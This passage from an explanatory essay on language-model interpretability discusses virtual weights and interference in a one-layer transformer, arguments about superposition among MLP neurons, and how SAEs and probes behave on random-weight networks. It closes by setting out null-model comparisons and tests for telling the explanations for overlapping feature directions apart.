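where s is the activation of the source, which is 1 when the source token is present and 0 when it is absent. If the source is present, a weight of 2 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 toward a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026, over 100 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

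A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has negative helpfulness because it only makes a wrong token more likely. But removing a weight of 2 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 lowers the loss by less than 0.0001, so training puts little pressure on the weight to change.

For the rest of the model, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, which gave them about 331 million virtual weights in total. A weight's size did not reliably indicate its importance. A latent for Chinese text had large weights that were mostly helpful, but for a latent that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights favored tokens in Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within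 each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights left about 100 million and raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.4. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Keeping 90% of the sample's total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Interference is therefore only part of the reason the model is hard to read, and Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of units would help more than a better way to filter the weights.

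The "utions" example is strong evidence because it involves only tokens, so neither an SAE nor a transcoder can have created the connection. In the sample, the total harm from harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. But the model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harm.

The stray connections also don't look entirely random, since "utions", "ely" and "ATION" are all word endings, the right kind of token to follow "IN". Related tokens may share directions because sharing usually helps, and the wrong endings may be a side effect. If so, packing and related concepts both contribute to the interference.

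### Is there superposition among the neurons?

Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The claim applies to models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere. It rests on four reasons of unequal strength.

The best-supported answer is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because all layers share the residual stream, while each MLP block has its own neurons. In Turner and colleagues' model, 4,096 tokens had to share 256 dimensions, while the MLP block had 1,024 neurons. The neurons may still need some compression, since a model may store more facts than it has neurons, a difficulty that Linsefors also takes up.

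Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If a neuron reads from an already noisy residual stream and also takes part in several unrelated computations, the errors add up. Their severity depends on how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues' toy network computed absolute values with fewer neurons than separate circuits would need, so superposition among neurons is possible when features are sparse enough.

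*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* casts doubt on another apparent example, a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. It traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. This removes one piece of evidence against Linsefors, but it doesn't show that neurons can't compute in superposition.

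The next reason is that correcting the errors probably takes more computation than it's worth. But simple corrections can take very little. In Prieto and colleagues' network, a bias and a ReLU were enough to suppress "Beatles" where it didn't belong. In the one-layer transformer, other paths lowered the score of "utions" so much that the stray connection hardly affected the output. These small networks don't show whether correction would still take so little computation over dozens of layers.

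Finally, Linsefors points to VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into simple parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, including Linsefors, reports that VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If each part does one job, the jobs don't need to share neurons. But a decomposition can miss rare parts, just as Sonnet's SAEs lacked latents for many London boroughs, or merge several parts into one, so the count is informative only if the method finds nearly all the parts.

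Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, which gives independent support, though a neuron could still add them at different times. Linsefors's claim about the residual stream is therefore better supported than the claim about neurons, which is plausible but depends on how sparse the features are in a large model.

### Interpretable latents in a random network

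Tools can also find structure that did not come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. Another used the models' weights from before training.

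One control experiment used the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. This removed any consistent link between a token and its activations.

A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 latents per SAE and used each description to predict which tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction gave broadly similar results. The gap between the trained and random versions was clearer in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier test on a one-layer model with shuffled weights.

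A random network can produce interpretable latents because it still processes the same token consistently. If "bridge" always enters as the same vector, an SAE can learn a latent for it, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens only in the trained models. Training changed what the latents represent, but the standard scores largely failed to reflect the change.

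*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The name comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis, which involved many statistical tests with no correction for their number, found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper describes a similar experiment on a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activation space correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

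A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it would not solve the harder problem that a result can be far above chance and still no better than a random network's. If guessing gives 50%, and a probe scores 75% on a trained model and 70% on a random one, training accounts for only 5 of the 25 points above chance.

A null model is a comparison system that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found, so different null models test different claims. Shuffled labels show how much a probe can achieve by fitting noise. Fully random weights show what the text and the architecture provide without training. Randomizing a single block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and partly trained models show when the result appears. Many of these tests take little compute. If a real result beats the results from all 20 random versions, the chance of this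 happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%.

Several incompatible explanations can predict a network's behavior equally well, so an explanation that beats a null model may not be the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem. For example, in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer toward their own task when added separately, but toward an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so ordinary steering vectors may not behave this way. But a vector that steers toward a concept evidently doesn't have to represent only that concept.

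### Which feature claims survive

The comparison with random networks shows that neither high average interpretability scores nor good reconstruction alone is evidence that an SAE has found learned features. Claims about particular directions can still hold, depending on the evidence for them.

A random network might also have latents that fire on Arabic characters, as the Arabic-script latent in the one-layer model does, since each character has its own consistent vector. But removing that latent's contribution made the one-layer model worse at predicting Arabic. This effect depends on training, because a random network has no useful predictions to damage. The same is true of the effect of ablating the Portuguese directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

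The Golden Gate Bridge latent probably reflects something the model learned, because it responds to the bridge in several languages and in images. A random network would be unlikely to connect the bridge's Japanese name with a photograph of it. There is also good evidence for the direction for unknown names, from ablation and from steering experiments that used random latents as a control.

### Telling the explanations apart

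These results show that training gave the directions a role in the model, but not why they overlap. To find that out, one has to vary the model, the concepts and the tool separately:

| Test | Packing by the network | Related concepts | An effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train wider models on the same text | Overlap shrinks | Overlap shrinks for correlated words but stays for "animal" and "mammal" | Overlap depends more on the tool's settings |
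| Compare overlap with co-occurrence | Concepts that rarely occur together overlap most | Concepts that often occur together overlap most | The pattern depends on the tool |
| Measure the same concepts with another tool | Overlap stays | Overlap stays | Overlap changes |
| Remove connections that the overlap creates | Loss falls or hardly changes | Loss rises | No consistent effect |
| Randomize the weights | Overlap falls to chance | Overlap falls to chance | Some overlap remains |

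No single row is enough to tell where the overlap lies. Feature absorption, for example, makes an SAE's latents overlap when their concepts occur together, and related concepts would produce the same pattern. Measurements of superposition can be ambiguous in the same way. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses SAE activations to estimate how many features a layer effectively has, so any distortion by the SAE affects the estimate.

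One could compute directions for the bridge and Alcatraz without a sparsity penalty, by taking differences of means over labelled sentences. Each landmark would need its own comparison texts, because subtracting the same average from both would itself create overlap. If the two directions were nearly at right angles, the overlap between the latents would probably come from the SAE. If they still overlapped, one could repeat the measurement in wider models trained on the same text. If the overlap shrank with width, that would suggest compression. If it stayed, that would suggest the model represents something the two landmarks share, such as being in San Francisco.
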